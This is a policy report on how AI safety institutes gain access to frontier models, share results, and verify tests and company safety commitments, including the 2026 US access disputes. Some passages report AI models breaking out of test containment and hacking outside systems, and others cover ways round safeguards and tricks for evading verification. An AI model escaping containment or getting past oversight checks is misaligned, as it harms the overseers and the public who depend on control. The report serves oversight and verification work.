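Wider access poses real risks to developers. Researchers have used next-word probabilities to work out details of a closed model's architecture, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, issuing accounts that expire and recording what evaluators do. Charnock and colleagues conclude that Level 2 is "clearly within reach". They argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks, because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. That argument is weak, since accepting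 a one-week black-box test shows only that a company finds that test worthwhile. But Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so some evaluators may already have better access than anyone has announced.

### What evaluators should tell whom

An evaluator who gets access must then decide what to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (8 July 2026), an essay in a series by members of the Network, recommends openness by default. It says evaluators should at least state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest.

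The institute recommends withholding dangerous test material, insights from attacks on safeguards, and questions that could leak into training data. Evaluators who keep a dataset secret should still explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps provide harmless made-up examples. How much they disclose should also depend on whether the audience is the public, a trusted body such as a government, or the system's developer.

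In a hypothetical case, an institute asks a model 80 questions about handling pathogens and gets usable help on 12 of them, or 15%. The public report would give the purpose of the test, the model version, how experts wrote and checked the questions, and the score with its confidence interval (roughly 9 to 24%). Other governments could also see the prompts that got past the model's refusals. The developer would receive the 12 conversations, because it cannot easily fix a flaw it has not seen.

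However, the Canadian institute warns that developers can use released questions to generate similar training data, and says that only withholding a large share of the questions would substantially reduce the risk. A developer that trained on those 12 conversations might score zero on them next year without having made the model much safer. The institute running the test would therefore need a second set of questions that the developer never sees. The Canadian institute says evaluators are still debating how many questions to withhold.

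It is also unclear who counts as trusted. The Canadian institute's examples include the Network's members, which leaves out China and most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. When the Network's members published their points of agreement in February, they still listed what information to share as an open question, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

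### The access dispute of 2026

Until 2026, outside testing depended mainly on what developers would agree to. That year the US government also began to decide who could see American models.

On 2 June an executive order asked developers to voluntarily submit their models for 30 days of testing before general release. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the US government would get its preview before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold would determine which models the order covered. Britain still had early access at this point. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models before release.

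By then neither model was available. On 12 June the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either one. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order is on record, but the reason for it is less clear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter that gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the method was narrow and exposed only minor, already known software flaws. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

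The order was also legally new. Export controls require a company to get permission before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), notes that the department had consistently advised that a foreigner's remote use of software on a company's servers was not an export. Three opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on the department's website. The order treated access as an export, so a British tester would need an American licence to send the model a prompt.

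The government lifted its controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5, as the Commerce Department and Anthropic both told Fortune (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the controls "are withdrawn", and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's reason, the department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", meaning the risk that the technology reaches the wrong hands. That wording does not give up the department's claim that it may control access. According to DW, Reuters saw a letter in which Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to in return, including a promise to detect and address security risks proactively.

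Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took it away days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency did not begin testing Mythos 5 until 10 September, after Anthropic had released a newer version.

AISI did not get that newer version, Mythos 5.1, before its launch on 1 September. The Financial Times first reported this, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed it in a letter to a parliamentary committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access. Nobody has officially explained why. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos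 5 to selected American organisations, yet AISI was able to test it.

A possible explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited unnamed sources, including a senior US official who called this "our policy with every new frontier model". The White House did not comment. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The US official's description is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, unless the US government had finished its own review first.

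The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US had dropped the request. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters, whose story CNA carried. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said publicly that the UK had worked with the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, so the British side has officially confirmed the restoration. AISI's published work also supports it. On 1 December, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) reported tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

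### What depends on another state's goodwill

In the December test, AISI used a simulated company network that it had built with no deliberate way in and expected to challenge models for months. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 worth of computing. Without early access, British officials could have learned this only after the public release, and the public version's stricter safeguards might have hidden the ability.

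Requiring foreign testers to wait until the home government finishes can do nearly as much damage as banning them. Under the June order, the US government's preview takes up to 30 days. If a foreign institute could start only after that, and then took the 20 business days in the EU Code, it could delay the release of a finished model by about two months. Most companies competing with each other would release the model without waiting, and the foreign institute would test it afterwards.

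The American position is not unreasonable. A model that can break into company networks also endangers American systems, and officials wanted to secure those before sharing it. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. But the policy has a drawback for the US. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, observed that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI, so excluding AISI means fewer people look for flaws in American models. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* collects this and other reactions. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thought that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious".

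Access remains fragile, although McBride's verdict looked too harsh after October. Narayan told Parliament that AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He acknowledged the limits of the new arrangement, telling Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

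The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute without legal powers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could deal with a reluctant company by barring untested models from the British market, but it could not override an American order. A developer facing both would probably stop selling in Britain. In a white paper summarised in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommend guarantees between governments instead of commercial contracts. A guarantee would be harder to abandon quietly. But if it took the form of a non-binding memorandum, it would itself be soft law, and a government that feared for its security could set it aside overnight, as the Commerce Department did with its own earlier advice.

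Anyone who relies on AISI's findings also needs to know which models it has not seen. Narayan told Parliament in January 2026 that the British government does not give a "running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Outsiders learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper and a letter to MPs. An institute could keep its negotiations confidential and still publish, after each major release, whether it had tested the model beforehand, for how long and at what level of access. Without such a record, a scientific panel that cites an institute's results may assume a model is safe when the institute had little or no access to it.

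### Five working arrangements

Institutes can work together without all of them seeing every model and result. The main options differ in what they expose and how useful the results are.

| Arrangement | What it reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test only open-weight models | Nothing about the model that is not already public | Evidence is months behind the frontier |
| One host tests, others review | The model to the host, and logs to the reviewers | Everyone depends on the host's access and skill |
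| Each party tests its own models by a shared protocol | Scores and settings | Each party marks its own work |
| Secure rooms or enclaves | Agreed results, and whatever visitors remember | Slow and expensive, with few trials so far |
| Tiered reports | Most to a few governments and the developer, least to the public | Everyone else takes the details on trust |

Testing open-weight models is the easiest option, and it gives every institute white-box access. No foreign government can take back a file that an institute has already downloaded. However, open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. AISI reports on its website that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. METR estimates that the length of software tasks models can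 complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind could complete tasks only about a quarter to half as long. Hacking ability may not grow at the same rate, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how much a norm based only on open-weight models could understate the abilities of leading closed models.

Letting one host run the tests suits a group where only one member has good access to the models. The Network's languages exercise, which Singapore ran and other institutes graded, worked partly this way. Reviewers can regrade stored answers and find scoring mistakes, but they cannot check whether better prompts would have produced a more dangerous answer, which is usually what they most want to know. When a host loses access, as AISI did in September, its partners lose it too.

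Having each party test its own models may be the only arrangement for closed models that rivals would accept, because no model has to cross a border. The Network's *Best Practice* could serve as a starting point, but it is for third-party evaluators, and a government testing its own national champion is not really a third party. The results would be of little use unless someone could check them and confirm that the tested model was the one in use.

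Secure rooms and enclaves deal most directly with distrust on both sides. In a secure room, evaluators visit the developer's premises, work under escort and leave with only what the two sides have agreed. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that serves the same purpose. The developer loads the model, the institute loads its questions, and the machine runs agreed code and releases only the score, so neither side sees the other's secret. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations that keep test data private, but Charnock and colleagues judge that such tools must become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations. Current enclaves also need every party to be online at the same time.

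Tiered reports can accompany any of the other four arrangements. The public tier matters most to drafters of an international text, because every negotiating state can read it. If a sentence in the text relies on a restricted annex, most signatories must accept a conclusion they cannot examine. A sensible mixture would use open-weight models to compare methods among as many countries as possible, hosts or secure rooms for the newest closed models, and a public report detailed enough to quote.

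### What rivals can safely share

Sharing models and results is harder between rivals, and the most important case is the United States and China. According to Bucknall and colleagues, researchers in these two countries collaborate with each other more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. Their governments have done much less. By early 2025, the main results were one dedicated dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and an agreement that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

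Bucknall and colleagues ask which technical safety work such rivals could share, and use four risks as criteria. Cooperation might make AI in general more capable, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the other side a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. They apply these criteria to four areas:

- **Verification methods** are ways to confirm a claim about a system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The research seldom makes AI more capable. Its main dangers are that inspectors learn too much about a data centre, or that a rival builds in a hidden way to cheat. Developing the tools in the open, with rewards for finding flaws, would help.
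- **Protocols** are written procedures and good practices. Sharing them exposes little because they mostly record what everyone already knows. The danger is political, since states and companies use standard-setting to promote their own interests.
- **Infrastructure** covers shared computers and software. Rivals could divert computing power to harmful projects or tamper with common tools, although general testing software such as AISI's Inspect probably exposes no secrets.
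- **Evaluations** can reveal elicitation techniques that also make a rival's model perform better. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress.

They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification methods and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against work on the harder two.

The ranking has a serious limitation, which the paper acknowledges, in that it considers the risks of each area but not its particular benefits. Protocols score well because they contain little that is new, but rivals may therefore gain little by sharing them. Verification may also look safe partly because so much of it is undeveloped. The paper describes formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, as severely underdeveloped for language models.

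The categories also overlap. The Network's *Best Practice* is a protocol, but much of it concerns elicitation, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the more sensitive parts of evaluation. The subject of the work is probably a better guide to its sensitivity than its category. A shared evaluation of whether models invent facts exposes almost nothing, while a shared evaluation of whether they can attack a power grid exposes a great deal. Bucknall and colleagues also make this distinction, which is more useful to a government official than the overall ranking.

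The paper is also out of date, because it appeared in 2025, before the US government claimed the power to treat access to a model as an export. If an American institute wanted to let Chinese colleagues query a closed American model, its lawyers would now have to consider the June 2026 order, even though the government withdrew it.

American and Chinese scientists still meet, as they did at a conference on AI safety in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026. The steering committee listed in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, all in their individual capacities. They produced a list of research priorities, which Bucknall and colleagues would call coordination, where parties pursue a common goal separately, rather than collaboration, where they do the work together. As a modest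 next step, American and Chinese teams could try the grading round of a ring trial, using an open-weight model's answers in English and Mandarin on a subject such as false medical advice. Neither side would have to reveal a model, a secret test or a method of attack.

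## Checking test results and checking promises

Two teams that grade the same public answers can check each other's marks, but most results that matter to a norm are harder to check. An institute may report a score for a model that outsiders cannot run, and a company may announce that it has kept a promise when only its own staff could know. Anyone relying on such reports has to ask separately whether the tested model was the one the public got, whether the evaluator did what it reports, and whether a party is keeping a promise that no court will enforce. Engineers have useful tools for checking models and evaluators but hardly any for checking promises, where the evidence comes mostly from outsiders who read company documents.

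### Was the tested model the one in use?

The simplest tool is a fingerprint of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training. A hash function computes the fingerprint, a short string of characters, from the file of weights. Changing one number in the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. An institute can therefore publish the fingerprint of the file it tested, and anyone who holds the file in use can compute its fingerprint and check that the two match.

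Fingerprint checks already work for open-weight models, using free software. They are much weaker for closed models, because only the developer holds the file, and a dishonest developer could fingerprint one model and serve another. Companies also often compress a model to run it more cheaply, which changes the fingerprint even if the answers barely change. And the fingerprint doesn't cover the filters, instructions and tools around the model. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards deliberately switched off, so the tested system and the public one were bound to differ even if their weights were identical. An institute would do better to fingerprint each component separately, so that readers can see which ones changed.

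Hardware attestation is meant to prevent a dishonest developer from misreporting which model and software it has loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the developer loads a model, the chip computes a fingerprint of the model and its software and signs the result with that key. Anyone can check the signature against a public key from the manufacturer. If the signature is valid, a genuine chip loaded exactly that model and software.

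Server chips with this function are on sale, and in 2025 *Attestable Audits*, a paper by researchers at Cambridge, described a prototype that ran ordinary benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model inside an enclave. The method's weak point is its assumption that nobody can extract the signing key from the chip. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from Intel processors using physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000. A developer always has physical access to its own servers, so this is a realistic threat for AI testing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggested that auditors could inspect data centres for tampered chips, including tampered enclaves. That would help, but only if the auditors were given access.

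Attestation also requires everyone to trust the chip manufacturer. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so a Chinese institute may trust Nvidia's signature no more than OpenAI's own assurances.

An institute with none of this can still compare the model's behaviour. It runs a fixed set of prompts during the test and again on the public version, then checks whether the answers differ by more than the model's usual randomness. This would probably detect a swap for a different model but miss light retraining. The check is cheap and needs no cooperation from the developer after release.

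### Did the evaluator do what it reports?

Evaluators can get a wrong result in good faith, as the Network's pilot showed. They can also change the questions after seeing the answers, or run a test five times and report only the best run. Readers should be most suspicious of reassuring results, since few developers would fake a test to make their own model look dangerous.

An institute can prove that it hasn't changed its private test set by publishing a hash of it in advance. It puts the questions, official answers and grading guide into one file, adds a long random string and publishes the hash. Without the random string, an outsider could guess the questions and check each guess against the hash. After the test, the institute shows the file to a referee, perhaps another institute, who recomputes the hash. A match proves that nobody has altered the file since the hash was published. With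 a slightly more complex method called a hash tree, the institute can reveal a few questions and prove that they were in the original set while keeping the rest secret. Cryptographers have used such commitments for decades, and they require almost no resources. They don't prove that the questions were good or that none had leaked.

Signed logs offer a similar check on the answers. The testing software records each prompt, answer and setting, adds to each entry a hash of the one before it, and signs the whole chain. If someone later edits an entry, every hash after it stops matching. This technique is also mature, and web browsers rely on public logs built in much the same way to catch forged website certificates. But a tester can still invent an entry before signing it, or throw away a whole run and sign only the next. Institutes could make it harder to discard runs unnoticed by registering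 each one before it starts, as medical researchers register trials.

A second team that repeats the test does not have to trust the first team's records. But its score will differ somewhat even if everyone is honest. In the earlier example with invented figures, the teams' scores were spread over about five points. A repeat can therefore expose a grossly false result but not a modestly inflated one. It also requires access to the model, which is often scarce.

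Evaluators also need to be checked for conflicts of interest, and disclosing these conflicts requires no cryptography. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes what an evaluation report should disclose, notes that the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice appeared to require such checks when outside auditors take part, but not a statement about conflicts of interest in the report to the regulator.

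### How many records to check

A referee with 6,000 logged answers will not read them all, but can check a random sample. If a share *f* of the answers is faulty, the chance that *n* random draws all miss the faulty ones is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 5% of the answers are faulty, the chance of finding at least one in 60 draws is about 95%.

The chance of finding a faulty record depends heavily on the share of records that are faulty, and hardly at all on the total number. For the same share, checking 60 records out of 400 gives a 96% chance, and checking 60 out of 40,000 gives 95%.

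| Share of records that are faulty | Chance that a check of 60 finds one | Records to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99% | 36 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The 8% row shows why a small sample is worth taking. To raise a score from 80% to 88% on 400 prompts, a cheat would have to alter 32 records, or 8% of them. A referee who read a sample of 60 would almost certainly find at least one. Changing a score enough to matter requires altering many records, at least if the cheat works by editing answers.

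The method has serious weaknesses. It cannot find runs that the tester never logged, so a tester who runs a test five times and logs only the best result can pass. If the institute tested the wrong model, every record is wrong in the same way and none stands out. The sample must also be random, so the institute has to commit to its log by publishing a hash of it before anyone draws the sample. The formula assumes that the referee recognises every fault. A referee who notices only half of them has a 78% chance of catching at least one, instead of 95%.

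Sampling is also a poor way to find a single decisive event. If an agent escaped from its test environment in one of 6,000 runs, a referee who reads 60 logs at random has a 1% chance of finding the escape. Searching all 6,000 by keyword or with a model would work better.

A verified test result also does not certify that a model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, quotes AISI's statement that evaluations cannot currently act as a "certification" function. It also reports the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that scores well is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. Low scores are therefore more informative, provided that the testers tried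 hard to draw out the ability, but effort is one of the hardest things to verify from a log.

### Two nuclear explosions in 1988

Rivals have tested verification methods together before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither ratified it for 16 years, but both said they would respect the limit, so for most of that time it worked much like soft law.

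American officials used seismic readings to accuse the Soviet Union of probable violations, but scientists disagreed about how to interpret the readings. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada explosions overestimates the size of Soviet ones. The governments argued about compliance before they had agreed on how to calibrate the instruments.

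In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, first in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and then in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans favoured using a cable buried near the device. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed of the crushing indicates the size of the explosion. The Soviet side preferred seismic measurement. A new verification protocol, signed in June 1990, allowed both methods, and the treaty came into force that December. Bucknall and colleagues credit such work with helping to advance arms control agreements.

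Neither government had to admit a breach, because the scientists were checking their instruments against explosions that everyone knew about. A similar test for AI could be quite small. American and Chinese engineers could run a public open-weight model in each other's data centres and try to confirm from outside which model was running, while the hosts secretly swapped in a different one on some days. Both governments could use the error rate to judge how far to trust the method before relying on it for anything important.

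The comparison is limited because safety, unlike the size of an explosion, is not a single physical quantity. The two governments also owned the bombs, whereas private companies own most of the models and would have to agree.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The promise that is easiest to check came out of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later, bringing the total to 20.

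By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not, including all three Chinese signatories. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name only six, leaving out IBM and Samsung.

Whether 12 out of 20 is a good result depends on what would have happened without the summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so days before the meeting. The other nine companies published theirs afterwards. Some of them might have written one anyway, but it is hard to believe that all nine would have, so the promise probably had some effect.

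Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the quality of all twelve frameworks, scoring them from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

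The researchers scored what the documents commit a company to do, not what it does, so a firm with good practices but a thin document scores badly. They deliberately set the benchmark at the level of industries with decades of experience. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and the researchers disclose this connection.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Companies often used phrases such as "may consider" when describing big decisions, including whether to pause development. All twelve also scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The lack of this promise undermines many of the technical methods for checking evaluators, because a signed log is of little use to the public if the developer can stop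 the evaluator from publishing it.

Stelling and colleagues found one clear breach. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually reports test results, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. They also describe a case that is harder to classify, in which xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final version left them out. A company that may rewrite its promises at any time can avoid breaking them. Outsiders therefore need a dated record of changes, with reasons, to tell an honest revision from an attempt to avoid a commitment.

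### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

An older set of promises gives better evidence of how companies behave. In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments, using public evidence from the companies up to the end of 2024. The mean score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

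Two scorers judged each of the 480 combinations separately and agreed on 75.6% of them before discussion. About half the indicators were met, so two people guessing at those rates would agree about 50% of the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect. Vague wording was the main cause of disagreement. For example, nobody can say for certain whether a company has fulfilled a promise to "advance privacy".

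Some scores may also be poor measures of what companies did. The companies did best on watermarking, at 92%, partly because those that make no images or audio passed automatically. They did worst on protecting model weights from theft, at 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Some of those 11 may have good security but sensibly keep it secret. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish anything.

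Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Peer pressure or company size might explain the gap, since the members are the largest developers and would have had safety teams anyway. The study has no measurement from before the commitments, so it cannot show how much the companies changed. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, which also helps them advertise those models.

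### The Hiroshima reports

Companies that follow the G7's Hiroshima code report on their own conduct in a standard form. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counts 19 first responses, published in April 2025, while the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round.

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* draws on early reports from 20 organisations. The OECD announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure (OECD, 2025). The reports cannot support quite so firm a statement, because companies wrote them about themselves. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, each organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge and must complete the framework again every year.

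There is no adherence score for the Hiroshima code, and nobody could derive one from these reports. But participants told the OECD that the reporting exercise helped them coordinate internally and build expertise, and a company that has to describe its risk process every year may well improve it.

The OECD presented a revised Hiroshima form in June 2026, with reports due by 1 September for the next analysis. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's 100 largest companies, found that 71 reported some measure against AI risks but rarely linked a measure to a particular risk. The revised form still omits the most useful question, which is what risks an organisation faces and which measure addresses each one. A company could complete the form without naming a single risk. Adding the question would need no verification technology and would let readers spot risks for which a company lists no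 measure.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The controls should also keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways, which several companies' models had done that summer.

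Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would join a committee to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the text sets no penalties and does not state who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. An auditor whom the company picks, pays and instructs can be formally independent and still ask only easy questions.

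The accord is under ten weeks old in early December, too recent for anyone to judge adherence fairly, but Stelling and colleagues' scores from a year earlier provide a baseline. On internal audit, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored 0%, Google DeepMind and xAI 10%, and Anthropic 25%. On outside audit, Anthropic scored 75% and OpenAI 50%, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10%. Only OpenAI, at 90%, had a well-described board committee. The accord therefore calls for something that most signatories' published frameworks lacked. Rescoring the same criteria in late 2027 could show whether the documents had changed, but not whether the audits were any good.

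Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a "significant positive step" in a post that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces. Two weeks later, several hundred scientists took a different view of voluntary promises.

### The scientists' letter and the case for reputation

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack and to keep a registry of serious incidents. They argued that voluntary industry commitments are not enough, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. AFP, carried in Boursorama's *IA* (2026), counted 225 signatories from 21 countries, probably from an earlier list. In the short term, the scientists wanted developers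 to keep these models disconnected from outside networks. Companies would report every containment failure to the new body, which would eventually publish the reports, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

The summer's record supports them. OpenAI and Anthropic ranked first and second in the study of the 2023 commitments and took the top two places in the study of frameworks, yet both had models that broke into outside systems during tests, so high scores for promises did not predict good containment. But outsiders know about those incidents largely because the companies disclosed them, and a company that discloses more will look worse. Nobody knows how many incidents the low-scoring companies have not disclosed.

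Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly show engineering failures and are not evidence of an existential risk. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the signatories as also calling the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Even if LeCun is right about the cause, a shared registry of engineering failures is useful, as it is for airlines. Toby Walsh, a signatory, made the comparison with aviation and added that countries can cooperate on incident reports without adopting one system of regulation, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). The registry could begin as soft law, although the signatories want more than that.

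*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the best argument for reporting without legal force. Mengesha thinks transparency may be enough to substantially improve how companies and governments coordinate in a crisis. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and agencies state in advance what they would do in given scenarios. Because the filings would be standardised, dated and comparable, a company could not easily pretend later that it had promised something else. He also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing when they were unsure where the danger point lay, even though they wanted the joint effort to succeed. The registry would let each party know what the others plan to do, which makes it easier to act.

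That argument works for parties who are willing to act if others do, but much less well for a company that would rather not act at all. Mengesha seems to accept this, since his registry would not rely on reputation alone. It would also use incentives such as bonds that a company forfeits if it fails to do what it declared.

### How much checking a non-binding norm needs

A company has a reason to keep a promise if the chance of exposure times the cost of exposure exceeds the gain from breaking it. Suppose breaking a promise saves a company $10 million and exposure would cost it $50 million in lost customers. A chance of exposure above 20% is enough to deter it. If 5% of its records would show the breach, a referee can reach that chance by checking five records at random. If exposure would cost $11 million, the chance has to exceed about 91%, and the referee needs to check 47 records. If exposure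 would cost $8 million, no amount of checking will deter the company.

These figures are invented, but they show where the scientists and the defenders of voluntary norms disagree. A company that sells to hospitals and banks may lose a lot of money if it is caught breaking a promise, so light checking could do much to deter it. A company that believes it is months from a decisive lead over its rivals may gain more from cutting a corner than it would lose from any embarrassment. Better verification would not deter that company without a penalty, which domestic law can attach to a promise that began as voluntary. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

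How much checking a norm needs also depends on what it asks for. Anyone can check online whether a company has published a framework or filed its yearly report, which is how outsiders know that eight Seoul signatories had not. To check a promise to hire an independent auditor, outsiders also need the auditor's name, terms and conflicts of interest. Checking a claim that a model scores below some danger threshold takes nearly all the tools above, including a fingerprint of the model, a committed test set, a signed log with a random sample of its entries, and preferably a second team.

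A promise not to do something, such as training a very large model in secret, is the hardest kind to check. Belfield describes a proposal for auditors to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about what it is computing. Belfield presented this in 2024 as a possible next step for regulation, assuming that dangerous models will keep needing enormous, visible amounts of computing power. The proposal would be out of proportion for a voluntary text, since a government willing to let foreign auditors query its data centres would probably be willing to sign a treaty.

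## How countries with few experts can take part

To check a company's claim about a dangerous capability, a government needs programmers, computing power and people who can read a test log critically. The UN Panel found in July 2026 that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or to take a meaningful part in governing them. Their diplomats still have to decide whether to endorse texts that rest on such assessments.

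### How unequal the capacity is

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable new AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |

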